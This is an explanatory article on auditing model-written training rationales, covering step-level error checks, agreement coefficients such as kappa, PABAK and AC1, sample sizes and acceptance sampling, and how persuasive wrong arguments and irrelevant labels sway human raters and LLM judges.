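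A developer can avoid having experts check every rationale by training a model on their verdicts and having it check the rest. Zheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter checker that scored 86.6% on the average of F1 for false steps and F1 for correct ones. GPT-5.4, the best of 20 models that they only prompted to find errors, scored 75.4%. In a matched comparison, the physicians' review raised the share of errors the checker caught by 6.55 percentage points and reduced false alarms on error-free rationales from 5.6% to 2.1%. But the test errors were planted in the same way as the training errors, and the checker still missed almost half the cases in which a rationale skipped a necessary earlier step.

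People also find it easier to detect an error than to locate it. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on which step was the first false one. Allowing a difference of one step raised the second figure to 64.3%. A developer who deletes only the flagged sentence should therefore expect to delete the wrong one fairly often.

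Giving an LLM judge the correct answer does not seem to help it catch faulty solutions that reach that answer, which are the only faulty solutions left in a training set after an answer-match filter. In the main study, eight judges caught 29.9 percentage points more of the faulty solutions with wrong answers when they knew the right one. For faulty solutions with right answers, the change was −8.3 points (95% interval −19.6 to +3.0).

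### Where one step ends and the next begins

The error rate also depends on how the auditor divides the text into steps. If one claim in ten is false, independently of the others, then 10% of one-claim steps contain an error, compared with 27% of three-claim steps. Jiang and colleagues saw this effect when they divided the medical rationales into larger chunks of sentences. The untrained student's error rate was 60.1%, about twice the figure for numbered steps, and the trained student's was 77.5%. The error rate still rose after training, but both percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how the text was divided.

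*Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that most researchers start a new step at each blank line. It avoids having a language model make the cuts because the model placed them differently from run to run and might alter the text. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but checking them all costs more. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), a study of what each part of a rationale does, found that cutting 100 rationales by sentence instead of by paragraph raised the average number of pieces from 111.7 to 182.3.

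Agreement figures can hide differences in how annotators would divide a text into steps. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), the annotators classified parts of reasoning texts that one of the researchers had already divided by hand, so their high agreement does not show that they would have divided the texts in the same way. Agreement also depends on the question. In *GRACE* (2026), several LLM judges were unanimous about whether a step was faithful to its source text on 79.2% of steps, but about the type of error on only 62.1%. An auditor can compare two sets of rationales if the rule for dividing the text, the judge and the question stay the same, but comparing error rates from different papers is much riskier.

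Splitting a rationale into steps also loses the connection between them, so a step-level audit can pass every step of a rationale that ends in the wrong answer. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked which of two films had the director born first. It correctly gave both directors' birth years and correctly concluded that the director of *Moonstruck* was older, but answered *Please Give*.

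Annotators in that study examined 2,598 responses to questions that require several facts. In 145, every step was sound but the reasoning addressed the wrong question or failed to establish its answer. In another 371, at least one step lacked support, although the reasoning addressed the question and would have established its answer if its claims had been true. Checking only the steps would miss the first group, while the second would pass a check of whether the rationale supports its label. For the rental comment, the step "It contains no slur and no threat" is true, but an auditor also has to ask whether it supports the label "hateful".

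### False steps that leave the answer intact

Critics can reply that many false steps do no harm. Student models trained only on solutions with wrong answers improved almost as much in mathematics as those trained on solutions with right answers, and the manatee solution reaches the correct total despite using the wrong quantity. If false steps make neither the label nor the student model worse, experts' time may be better used elsewhere.

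The error in the manatee case matters because the method works only when the two numbers happen to be equal, so a student that learned it would fail when they differ. Other false steps don't affect the rest of the solution, such as a slip in an approach that the writer soon abandons. Yeadon and colleagues told annotators not to count a failed approach as an error, but to count any false claim made while trying it. An auditor who follows that rule will report some errors of this second kind.

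How much such errors matter depends on how the rationale is used. If the student model outputs only a label and the developer discards the training text, a false step matters only if it affects accuracy, and a control run may be a better use of money than a panel of experts. If the site sends the rationale to the person whose comment it removed, a made-up claim that the person was suspended is a false accusation, even though the comment was hateful.

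## Does high agreement on a small sample show that the rationales are good?

Human audits, automatic checks and step-level audits all rely at some point on people's verdicts about a sample of rationales. Even if two raters agree on nearly everything in a sample and reject very little of it, that does not show that the whole training set is good. Raters can agree that often without reading the rationales, and a set of 20,000 can contain more than a thousand faulty rationales even when a sample of 50 has none.

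### Agreement when nearly every rationale passes

Suppose raters A and B judge 100 rationales. Both accept 90 of them, A alone rejects five, B alone rejects five others, and they never reject the same one. They agree on 90% of the items. Since each accepts 95%, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and kappa comes out slightly below zero:

kappa = (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05

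If the raters had accepted 45 rationales together and rejected 45 together, they would also have agreed on 90%. Chance agreement would then have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

Raters can agree often and still have a low kappa, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. It affects many audits of rationales because most rationales pass. Gwet (2008) explains the cause in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. If two raters are each as good at recognizing sound rationales as faulty ones, and they make their mistakes independently, how often they agree depends only on their skill, but kappa also depends on how many rationales are faulty. Two raters who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of any dataset. By Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.81 if half the rationales are faulty, 0.33 if 3% are and 0.14 if 1% are.

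An auditor who measures kappa on a sample enriched with suspicious rationales will get a higher figure than the training set would give. In *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens list non-random sampling as a common mistake and warn that kappa has large standard errors when one class dominates.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, two of the experts agreed on 98.8% of 415 judgments, but their kappa was −0.006. These figures are consistent with the experts disagreeing on five items and never both rejecting the same one. If both had rejected one of the other 410 items, kappa would have been about 0.28.

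Kappa is zero whenever one rater gives every item the same verdict and the other rater's verdicts vary. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.00 for both. When agreement is perfect, kappa is either 1 or, if all the scores are identical, undefined (zero divided by zero), so the 0.00 for the 14 matching scores must be a convention.

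### PABAK and Gwet's AC1

Many researchers respond by reporting a coefficient that stays high when nearly everything passes. One is the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, where "bias" means a difference between the two raters' pass rates. As *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) explains, PABAK assumes that both verdicts are equally common and that the raters have the same pass rate. Chance agreement is then always 0.50, and for a yes-or-no question the formula is simply:

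PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

For raters A and B, this gives 0.80. PABAK is the percentage of agreement on a different scale. With *k* possible ratings, the formula is (*k* × agreement − 1) / (*k* − 1), so PABAK also rises when a rubric includes ratings that nobody uses. If A and B had used a five-point scale, given only 4s and 5s, and agreed on 90% of items, their PABAK would be 0.875.

Gwet's AC1 rests on a theory of guessing. Gwet supposes that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses, and that a guess produces agreement half the time. He estimates how often someone guesses from how evenly the verdicts are divided, as 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average pass rate. This equals 1 when half the items pass and approaches 0 when nearly all do. Chance agreement is half of it:

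chance agreement = 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095

AC1 = (0.900 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89

The theory also assumes that every rating made without guessing is correct. This is hard to accept in an audit of rationales, where a rater may feel certain that a persuasive but false argument is correct.

The table compares the coefficients in four cases. In the first three, each rater alone rejects five of the 100 rationales.

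| Verdicts | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept 90, and they never reject the same one | 90% | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Both accept 85 and both reject 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Both accept 45 and both reject 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Each accepts 95% at random, without reading | 90.5% on average | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Raters who never read a rationale would score slightly higher on PABAK and AC1 than A and B did. In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) make the general objection that both coefficients can be positive when raters choose independently, provided one verdict is much more common than the other. The coefficients also don't reflect whether the raters found the same faults. When the raters share five rejections instead of none, kappa rises from −0.05 to 0.44, while PABAK stays the same and AC1 falls a little.

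Two raters can agree often simply because both pass most traces, and this affects published figures too. In the AdaGuard audit by Kazemi Rad and colleagues, the figures for informativeness (agreement on 70 of 82 traces, AC1 0.818) imply that about 89% of the verdicts were passes. Two raters who each passed 89% of traces at random would have had an AC1 of about 0.76.

So a low kappa can reflect a real problem with the ratings. An auditor usually wants raters to pick out the faulty rationales, which is hard when few are faulty. If 3% of rationales are faulty and each rater is right 95% of the time, about 63% of the rationales a rater rejects will be sound. The raters' kappa of 0.33 hints at this problem, but it would be easy to miss from their AC1 of 0.89.

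Researchers differ in which agreement coefficients they report. *RupeeBias* (2026), in which people validated translations into Hinglish, leaves out kappa as uninformative and reports only PABAK. It describes the values as "almost perfect" on a verbal scale that Landis and Koch devised for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using that scale for AC1, because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable. The same caution applies to PABAK, because its chance term differs from kappa's. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance, so that nobody picks the most flattering one afterwards, and reporting it with the raw agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one alternative coefficient.

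For an audit with two raters, the simplest solution is to print all four counts: how many rationales both accepted, how many each alone rejected, and how many both rejected. Readers can calculate any coefficient from these. The report should also give the agreement on rejections:

agreement on rejections = 2 × both reject / (2 × both reject + only A rejects + only B rejects)

This is 0% for A and B, and 50% for raters who share five rejections.

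A long checklist of possible faults can also inflate agreement. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, three annotators chose from 31 types of bias for each sentence of a news article. For one sentence, one annotator picked two types and another picked three different ones. They still agreed on 26 of the 31 types, or 84%, because neither had picked them. Auditors who use such a checklist should report agreement for each fault separately.

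### How many rationales to read

Suppose the raters read 50 random rationales and find no faults. If 5.8% of the dataset were faulty, a sample of 50 would still contain no faults about 5% of the time (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05). The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below 5.8%. In the moderation dataset of 20,000 items, a 5.8% fault rate would mean about 1,160 faulty rationales. To lower the limit to 1%, the raters would have to read 299 rationales without finding a fault.

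If they find 5 faults in 100, the best estimate is 5%. A Wilson interval contains every true rate *p* that lies close enough to this estimate:

|0.05 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 100)

Solving for *p* gives a range from about 2.2% to 11.2%, or between 430 and 2,240 faulty rationales in the moderation dataset. The simpler interval in many textbooks replaces *p* with the estimate 0.05 on the right-hand side. It runs from 0.7% to 9.3% here, and its width is zero if the raters find no faults.

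Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend an exact interval instead of the textbook one, which performs badly when faults are rare. If the raters find *k* faults, the lower limit is the fault rate at which they would find *k* or more 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which they would find *k* or fewer 2.5% of the time. For 5 faults in 100, this gives 1.6% to 11.3%.

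An auditor can also calculate the smallest sample that gives the precision needed. Klie and colleagues did this for IMDB, a set of 24,799 film-review texts. To estimate the error rate to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, an auditor would have to read 260 texts if the true rate is about 2%, and 501 if it is about 5%. A margin of one point at 99% confidence would require 992 texts for a rate of 1% and 1,993 for a rate of 3%. The auditor has to guess the rate beforehand, and if the guess is too low, the sample will be too small.

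Few audits report an uncertainty interval. *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. Native speakers checked 2,200 translated tasks used to test AI agents and judged 94.2% good enough to answer, with a 95% interval of 92.0% to 96.4%. Hofman and colleagues calculated that interval using worst-case assumptions. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin would be about one point either way.

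All these calculations assume that faults occur independently. Klie and colleagues advise sampling whole sentences when annotators mark several phrases in each, because the phrases depend on one another. Similarly, 300 steps from 30 rationales provide less information than 300 steps from 300 rationales, because one false claim in a rationale often leads to others.

### Passing or failing a whole set

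A developer may only need to know whether the rationales are good enough to train on. Klie and colleagues propose *acceptance sampling*, which the US military first used to check deliveries of equipment. The auditor reads *n* items and accepts the whole set if no more than *c* are faulty. To choose *n* and *c*, the auditor first sets an acceptable fault rate *p*<sub>a</sub>, an unacceptable rate *p*<sub>r</sub>, and the risks of rejecting a good set (α) and accepting a bad one (β). If X is the number of faults in the sample, the plan must meet two conditions:

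P(X ≤ *c*) ≥ 1 − α, when the fault rate is *p*<sub>a</sub>

P(X ≤ *c*) ≤ β, when the fault rate is *p*<sub>r</sub>

Suppose the developer considers a 1% fault rate acceptable and a 5% rate unacceptable, and allows a 5% risk of rejecting a good set and a 10% risk of accepting a bad one. A plan that allows no faults (*c* = 0) can't meet both limits. It needs at least 45 readings to keep the risk of accepting a bad set within 10%, but with more than five readings, the risk of rejecting a good set exceeds 5%. Plans that allow one or two faults fail in the same way. The smallest plan that works is to read 132 rationales and accept the set if at most three are faulty. A set with 1% faults passes 95.6% of the time, and one with 5% faults passes 9.9% of the time.

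Between those rates, whether a set passes depends largely on chance. A set with a 3% fault rate passes 44% of the time. The probability that an accepted set is bad differs from the 9.9% because it also depends on how often the teacher model produces bad sets.

Klie and colleagues calculate that acceptance sampling can require up to 50% fewer readings than a confidence interval. The saving comes mainly from *sequential* plans, in which the auditor reads one rationale at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With the rates and risks above, an auditor following the standard sequential rule accepts the set if none of the first 55 rationales is faulty, or if only one of the first 95 is. The auditor rejects the set if two of the first 9 are faulty, or three of the first 49. If the set has been neither accepted nor rejected by the 132nd rationale, the auditor applies the fixed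 plan. More than half of all sets with 1% faults would pass after 55 readings.

A sequential plan reduces the sample size most when a set is clearly good or clearly bad. Klie and colleagues simulated one with error-rate limits of 1% and 3% on two datasets with known errors. For CoNLL 2003, where 6.4% of sentences contain an error, it took 92 sentences on average to reach a decision. For IMDB, whose error rate of 2.0% lies between the limits, it took 462. In both cases, the developer learns only whether the set passes and roughly what its fault rate is.

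### Faults concentrated in one class

An overall fault rate can hide a class of items where the rationales are much worse. Suppose 5% of the comments in the moderation dataset express hatred through sarcasm, and the teacher often misreads them, so that 30% of their rationales are faulty. Among the other comments, 1.6% are. The overall rate is then:

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1.6% = 3.0%

Sarcastic comments make up one-twentieth of the data but account for half of the faulty rationales. A random sample of 100 would contain about five sarcastic comments, one or two of them with faulty rationales. If one of the five had a faulty rationale, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate on sarcastic comments would run from 4% to 62%. About 22% of samples would include no faulty rationales for sarcastic comments. A student model trained on the full set could therefore learn to explain sarcasm badly without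 the audit revealing the problem.

In a stratified audit, the auditor samples each class separately. If the raters read 100 rationales from each group and find 30 faults among the sarcastic comments and 2 among the rest, they have rejected 32 out of 200, or 16%. That figure is far too high for the dataset as a whole, because half the sample came from a small class. The auditor has to weight each class by its share of the dataset:

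estimated fault rate = Σ (class's share of the dataset × fault rate in its sample)

This gives 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%.

The best way to divide the readings between the groups depends on what the auditor wants to estimate. Reading 100 rationales from each group gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points for sarcastic comments. If the auditor instead draws 200 rationales in proportion to group size, only 10 come from sarcastic comments, and the standard error for that group rises to 14.5 points. The equal split increases the standard error of the overall estimate only slightly, from 1.1 to 1.2 points.

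Sampling classes equally can add more error to the overall estimate when several of the classes are small. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human verdicts, the typical error in its estimated accuracy was 2.46 points when they sampled the groups in proportion to their size and 4.56 when they took equal numbers from each. The model's confidence did not have to be accurate, because they used it only to form the groups.

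### Adding an LLM judge

Choi and colleagues also examine a second use of human verdicts, which is to measure how often an LLM judge is wrong and correct its results accordingly. Applied to rationales, the method needs three numbers: the share of all rationales that the judge passes (*q*), the share of sound ones it passes (*s*) and the share of faulty ones it passes (*f*). The proportion of sound rationales is then:

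θ = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the judge passes 95% of the moderation rationales. On rationales that people have already rated, it passes 97% of the sound ones (*s*) and 40% of the faulty ones (*f*). The estimated share of sound rationales is θ = (0.95 − 0.40) / (0.97 − 0.40) = 0.965, so about 3.5% are faulty, although the judge rejected 5%. If *s* were 96% instead of 97%, the estimate of faulty rationales would fall to 1.8%. Measuring *s* with a standard error of even one percentage point takes about 290 sound rationales. Measuring *f* takes faulty ones, and people would have to read about 1,400 randomly sampled rationales to find 50 of them.

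Choi and colleagues give a formula for whether the judge saves any human work:

ratio = θ(1 − θ)(*s* − *f*)² / [θ√(*s*(1 − *s*)) + (1 − θ)√(*f*(1 − *f*))]²

When the ratio is above 1, using the corrected judge takes fewer human verdicts than a direct random audit of equal precision. In the moderation example the ratio is 0.33, so using the judge would take about three times as many verdicts, not counting the work of finding the faulty rationales.

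In the tests, eight models judged one another's answers. The ratio exceeded 1 for only 6 of 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but the ratio for that pair was only 0.25. When most answers are correct, a judge that passes almost everything will often be right but does little to separate correct answers from wrong ones. The tests used questions with known answers, and rationales are probably harder to judge.

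The judge may be more useful for dividing up the sample. An auditor could have people read some of the rationales the judge passes and some of those it rejects, then weight the results by the size of each group. In the moderation example, 42% of the rejected rationales would be faulty, compared with 1.5% of the others. The weighted estimate is valid however poor the judge is, because it relies only on the human verdicts.

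### Careless ratings and valid differences

Raters may disagree because one of them was careless, or because a label has more than one good reason. For the rental comment, one sound rationale is that the writer urges landlords to turn immigrants away. Another is that the writer blames every immigrant for damaged flats and so makes origin the reason to refuse them. A rater who has the second reason in mind may reject the first as missing the point, while a colleague accepts it. This disagreement lowers an agreement coefficient just as a careless error would, even though both raters read the comment carefully.

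A 2024 project called VariErr tried to separate labeling errors from legitimate variation. According to *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025), four experts labeled 500 sentence pairs for natural language inference and explained every label they chose. On average, each pair received 1.76 different labels and each label had 2.2 explanations. In a second round, the experts saw everyone's labels and explanations and judged whether each explanation was valid. A label counted as an error only if none of its explanations was judged valid. Labels that differed but had a valid explanation counted as legitimate variation.

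Auditors of rationales can use the same procedure when raters disagree. Each rater writes a reason for their verdict, reads the other's reason, and then decides again. A rater who overlooked a sentence will usually withdraw their verdict, while a real difference in interpretation should remain.

Zuo and colleagues had language models do both rounds. The models produced explanations for nearly every possible label, so the second round had to remove many of them. Llama-3.3-70B gave its own explanations an average validity score of 0.85 out of 1 when shown them one at a time, but 0.65 when shown all its explanations for the same item together. The other three models also gave lower scores when shown the explanations together. If people behave similarly, which the study did not test, raters who see a single rationale for each comment may be too generous.

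An auditor can check for carelessness more directly by planting errors. Hofman and colleagues mixed deliberately faulty translations into the items and report that their annotators reliably flagged them. A rater who misses obvious faults is probably not reading closely, so the auditor can discard that rater's verdicts. When careful raters still disagree, Menzner and Leidner recommend keeping the disagreement for later analysis. For training rationales, this could mean keeping both reasons for the rental comment, since a student model can learn from either.

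### Why agreement is not validity

A rubric may test for the wrong thing even when raters apply it consistently. If it covers only whether a rationale supports its label, careful raters will all correctly accept the rationale with the invented suspensions, and the false claim will stay in the training set. Raters can also agree on a wrong verdict. Klie and colleagues point out that well-known datasets contain many wrong labels despite high agreement among their annotators.

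A larger sample does not solve this problem. If the rubric leaves out grounding, 2,000 readings will give a very precise estimate of how many rationales support their labels but no estimate of how many contain invented facts. To find out whether the verdicts are right, an auditor has to compare some of them with evidence other than another rater's opinion. For the suspensions, the site's own records would be conclusive.

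## Can human and model raters spot a persuasive rationale that is wrong?

Two raters may agree that a rationale is sound because the same fluent error convinced them both, so choosing the pair of raters with the higher agreement can mean choosing the pair that finds fewer faults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rationales are faulty, and two raters each catch 30 of the faulty ones and wrongly reject 2% of the sound ones, with their wrongful rejections independent. If they also miss faults independently, they find 51 of the 100 between them, and their kappa is 0.15. If both are persuaded by the same 70 faulty rationales, they find only 30 between them, but their kappa is 0.61.

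How often raters spot a persuasive but wrong rationale depends on how easily a well-written argument sways them and whether they see it before forming their own view.

### How an argument changes people's ratings

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested whether a model's arguments can change people's minds about everyday matters. They took 100 multiple-choice questions, half from CommonsenseQA and half from Social IQA, a set about social situations. For each question they kept the right answer and one wrong answer, and GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against each. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o's argument for "bedroom" was that a bedroom is private, and its argument against was that in many households it is a shared space.

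People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each answer with the argument for it, five with the argument against it and five with both, for a total of 3,000 ratings. The researchers compared these with 1,000 ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no argument.

| Average human rating | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
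|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA, right answers | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social IQA, wrong answers | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| CommonsenseQA, right answers | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| CommonsenseQA, wrong answers | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point and lowered the ratings of right answers, shrinking the gap between them from nearly two points to about one. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues at length that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers may infer that it is no more than plausible. That explanation is a guess. Across all Social IQA ratings, the change after supporting arguments was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069). If the effect is real, supporting rationales could lead raters to accept wrong labels and doubt right ones.

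As in an audit, people in the experiment saw a single answer next to an argument for it, without the competing options. But they rated the answer rather than the argument, so the experiment is most relevant to audits that check whether the label is right.

Many audits don't test whether raters can spot a persuasive rationale for a wrong label. Wiegreffe and colleagues, for example, told raters to treat the label as correct. In *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks*, Mishra, Rahman and colleagues (2024) gave crowdworkers the same instruction and showed them only rationales for correct predictions. The average acceptability rating was close to 6 out of 7 on both question sets, although agreement between raters was very low (alpha 0.12 and 0.15). These ratings don't show whether a good argument for a wrong label would have fooled the same people.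 In a separate study, the researchers showed experts rationales for both right and wrong predictions, and the experts' trust in the rationales fell, so they evidently noticed some of the mistakes.

### How a model's suggestions change people's labels

Raters may also be influenced by the label itself. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers marked the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Most of the work used 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible themes and five annotators per excerpt. One group worked without help. The others saw themes GPT-4 had suggested, shown as plain text, as text attributed to AI, or already highlighted on the form.

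When the five annotators worked without GPT-4's suggestions, 40% of the themes it had picked were chosen by at least three of them. When they saw the suggestions, the figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the form displayed them. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. GPT-4's average F1 against the majority's labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the annotators had seen its suggestions as text. An auditor who saw only the results with suggestions would conclude that the annotators agreed well and that GPT-4 was good at the task.

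The annotators do not seem to have been careless. Those given suggestions spent longer on each excerpt, though they also had an extra question to answer. They failed the attention checks no more often than the others, so an auditor cannot rely on those checks to detect this kind of influence.

Some of the change may have been an improvement, since an unaided annotator with 20 themes to consider can easily overlook one that a suggestion would have brought to mind. The study had no independent record of the right answers, so it couldn't tell. But the suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show, with the theme "basing decisions on data" going from 4 excerpts to 19.

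As in an audit, people in this task reviewed a model's finished output, but the suggestions they saw came without reasons. A rater of the rental comment would see both the label "hateful" and an argument for it, and neither experiment measured their combined effect. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that showing several annotators the same suggestions inflates their agreement.

### When explanations help people find errors

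Explanations sometimes help people recognize a model's errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. When they saw only the model's answer, they agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. When they also saw its explanation, the figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, though they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

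The user study in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found the opposite. Reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer made people more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was right. The results may differ because participants in that study couldn't verify the solutions, whereas an LSAT question usually contains the information needed to test an argument about it. Moderators are closer to the LSAT situation when they can see the comment and the site's rule, but they are in the same position as the study's participants when they have to judge a claim about the commenter's past suspensions without access to the site's records.

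Some faults are also harder to see than others. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted different kinds of errors in chains of reasoning and found that people seldom noticed when a necessary step was missing. The paper suggests that readers may unknowingly fill the gap themselves. People who agreed with the model and trusted it more detected fewer errors. This does not prove that trust made them less careful, since finding an error would also reduce trust.

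### What sways LLM judges

Replacing people with models does not solve the problem. Palta and colleagues put the same questions to 17 language models and collected 13,600 ratings. Supporting arguments raised the models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice as much as they raised people's. Arguments against right answers lowered the ratings from OpenAI's models by about 1.7 points, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 points for the other models. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's models favored text from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, but the two groups of models also differed in other ways.

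Irrelevant information can also change a judge's verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small models pairs of summaries and asked which was better. The same model had written both summaries in each pair, and two people who compared 100 of the pairs called more than 90 of them ties. The researchers changed only the source labels. They labeled the first summary as written by a language model and the second as written by an older program, swapped the two labels, or used labels that carried no information.

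| Judge | First summary preferred, out of 1,000: no labels | First labeled as a language model's | Labels swapped | Uninformative labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The texts stayed the same, so the labels must have affected the verdicts. All five judges still favored the first summary after the labels were swapped, which means they weren't simply preferring whatever was attributed to a language model. Having labels at all seems to have pushed most of them toward the first summary, and the experiment doesn't explain why. The models were small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The experiment is good evidence that an auditor should hide irrelevant details from a judge, but weak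 evidence about which details will bias a stronger judge and in which direction.

A model judge can also agree well with people and still be a poor substitute for them. In *ACORN* (2024), Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues had five people rate each of 3,500 explanations of commonsense answers on eight criteria. When they replaced one randomly chosen person with a large model such as GPT-4o, agreement stayed the same or rose on most criteria. But when they compared four models' ratings with the majority's, the best correlation was 0.93 for whether an explanation contrasted the possible answers and only 0.54 for whether it contained unnecessary information.

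In a further test, the verdicts of two people and a model correlated with those of the full panel at 0.83, compared with 0.89 for three people. Adding a model to a group of three or more people made no difference or made the result slightly worse. These models are now old, but the test shows a general weakness in using agreement with people to decide whether a model is a good judge. If people overlook a persuasive error, a model that also overlooks it will agree with them.

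In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) studied which qualities make people prefer one rationale to another. They had three LLM judges score answers to mathematical and logical questions on 12 attributes. They then trained a program to use those scores to predict which answer people preferred, and estimated how much each attribute contributed to the prediction. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the strongest predictors. The researchers defined plausibility as sounding right "regardless of truth", so this result suggests that people reward rationales for sounding convincing as well as for being accurate.

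The judges disagreed on the details. On one of the two datasets, MT-Bench, conciseness counted against an answer when GPT-4o scored the attributes and in its favor when Gemini 2.5 Flash did, so auditors using different judges would have drawn opposite conclusions. Three of the researchers also scored a sample, but they did not measure how well they agreed with one another, so it is hard to say which judge was more accurate. The three judges in the medical audit similarly found very different rates of false steps.

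Style alone is an unreliable sign that a rationale is wrong. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), a study of models labeling classroom talk, rationales for wrong labels were often fluent and grammatically complex. Their wording still differed enough from that of rationales for correct labels to help predict which labels were wrong. Errors by GPT-5 and o3 were fairly easy to predict, but errors by Claude 4.5 Sonnet were harder, and the researchers expect the differences in wording to narrow as models write better.

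### Getting an independent answer first

The simplest defense against persuasion is to have the rater answer before seeing the argument. For the rental comment, an auditor could arrange the task in four steps:

1. The rater sees the comment and the site's rule, and chooses a label.
2. The rationale appears without the stored label, and the rater says which label it supports.
3. The rater compares each claim in the rationale with the comment and the rule.
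4. The stored label appears, and the form records any mismatch with the first two answers.

Step 1 preserves the rater's own opinion. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, suggestions seem to have changed participants' opinions in many cases. If the rater's opinion differs from the stored label, either may be wrong, and a second person can investigate. Raters can answer the question in step 2 fairly consistently. In ACORN, one of the criteria on which models best matched the human majority was which answer an explanation supported, with a correlation of 0.84. The auditor also has to blank out the label wherever the rationale states it, or raters can simply read the answer there. This is hard to do for a rationale that uses the word "hateful" in every sentence, but such a rationale may well be vacuous.

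The extra steps take time. The auditor also loses the benefit Wiegreffe and colleagues got from showing raters the label, so raters may mark down a good argument because they disagree with its conclusion. Recording each rater's own label separately at least lets the auditor see when this happens.

LLM judges can follow a similar order. Tapwal and colleagues had their judges first write notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations as evidence, then score the summaries from those notes alone, and finally give a verdict. The judges called 82% to 94% of the unlabeled pairs ties, and adding labels hardly changed these figures. Only telling the judges to consider the same four criteria was much less effective. Gemma still chose the first summary 680 times and the second 105 times when the first carried the language model's label.

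Nearly all the pairs really were ties, so a judge that answered "tie" every time would have looked even more robust. To show that the procedure is useful in an audit, someone would have to run it on rationales with known faults and check that the judge still finds them.

### Planting faults to measure the catch rate

An auditor can measure how many faults raters miss by adding rationales known to be wrong. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (Zhang and Wu, 2026) did this with 400 questions that each require several facts. A DeepSeek model had answered each question and written a rationale. Another prompt then produced three altered versions of the rationale: a harmless paraphrase, a version with a key name, date or relation swapped for a wrong one, and a version that pointed to a different answer. The evidence and the proposed answer stayed the same. The DeepSeek model then judged whether the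 answer was supported.

The prompt's wording strongly affected how often corrupted rationales changed the verifier's verdict. When the prompt told the verifier to check the rationale, corrupting it changed the verdict on 34% to 55% of items, depending on the question set and the kind of corruption. When the prompt asked only whether the answer was supported, corruption changed 10% to 22% of verdicts. Harmless paraphrases changed at most 4% under either prompt, so the verifier was reacting to the errors and not merely to new wording.

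The researchers had people inspect 48 of the planted faults to check whether they were valid. Six were not valid corruptions. Among the other 42, the verifier had accepted 16 faulty rationales.

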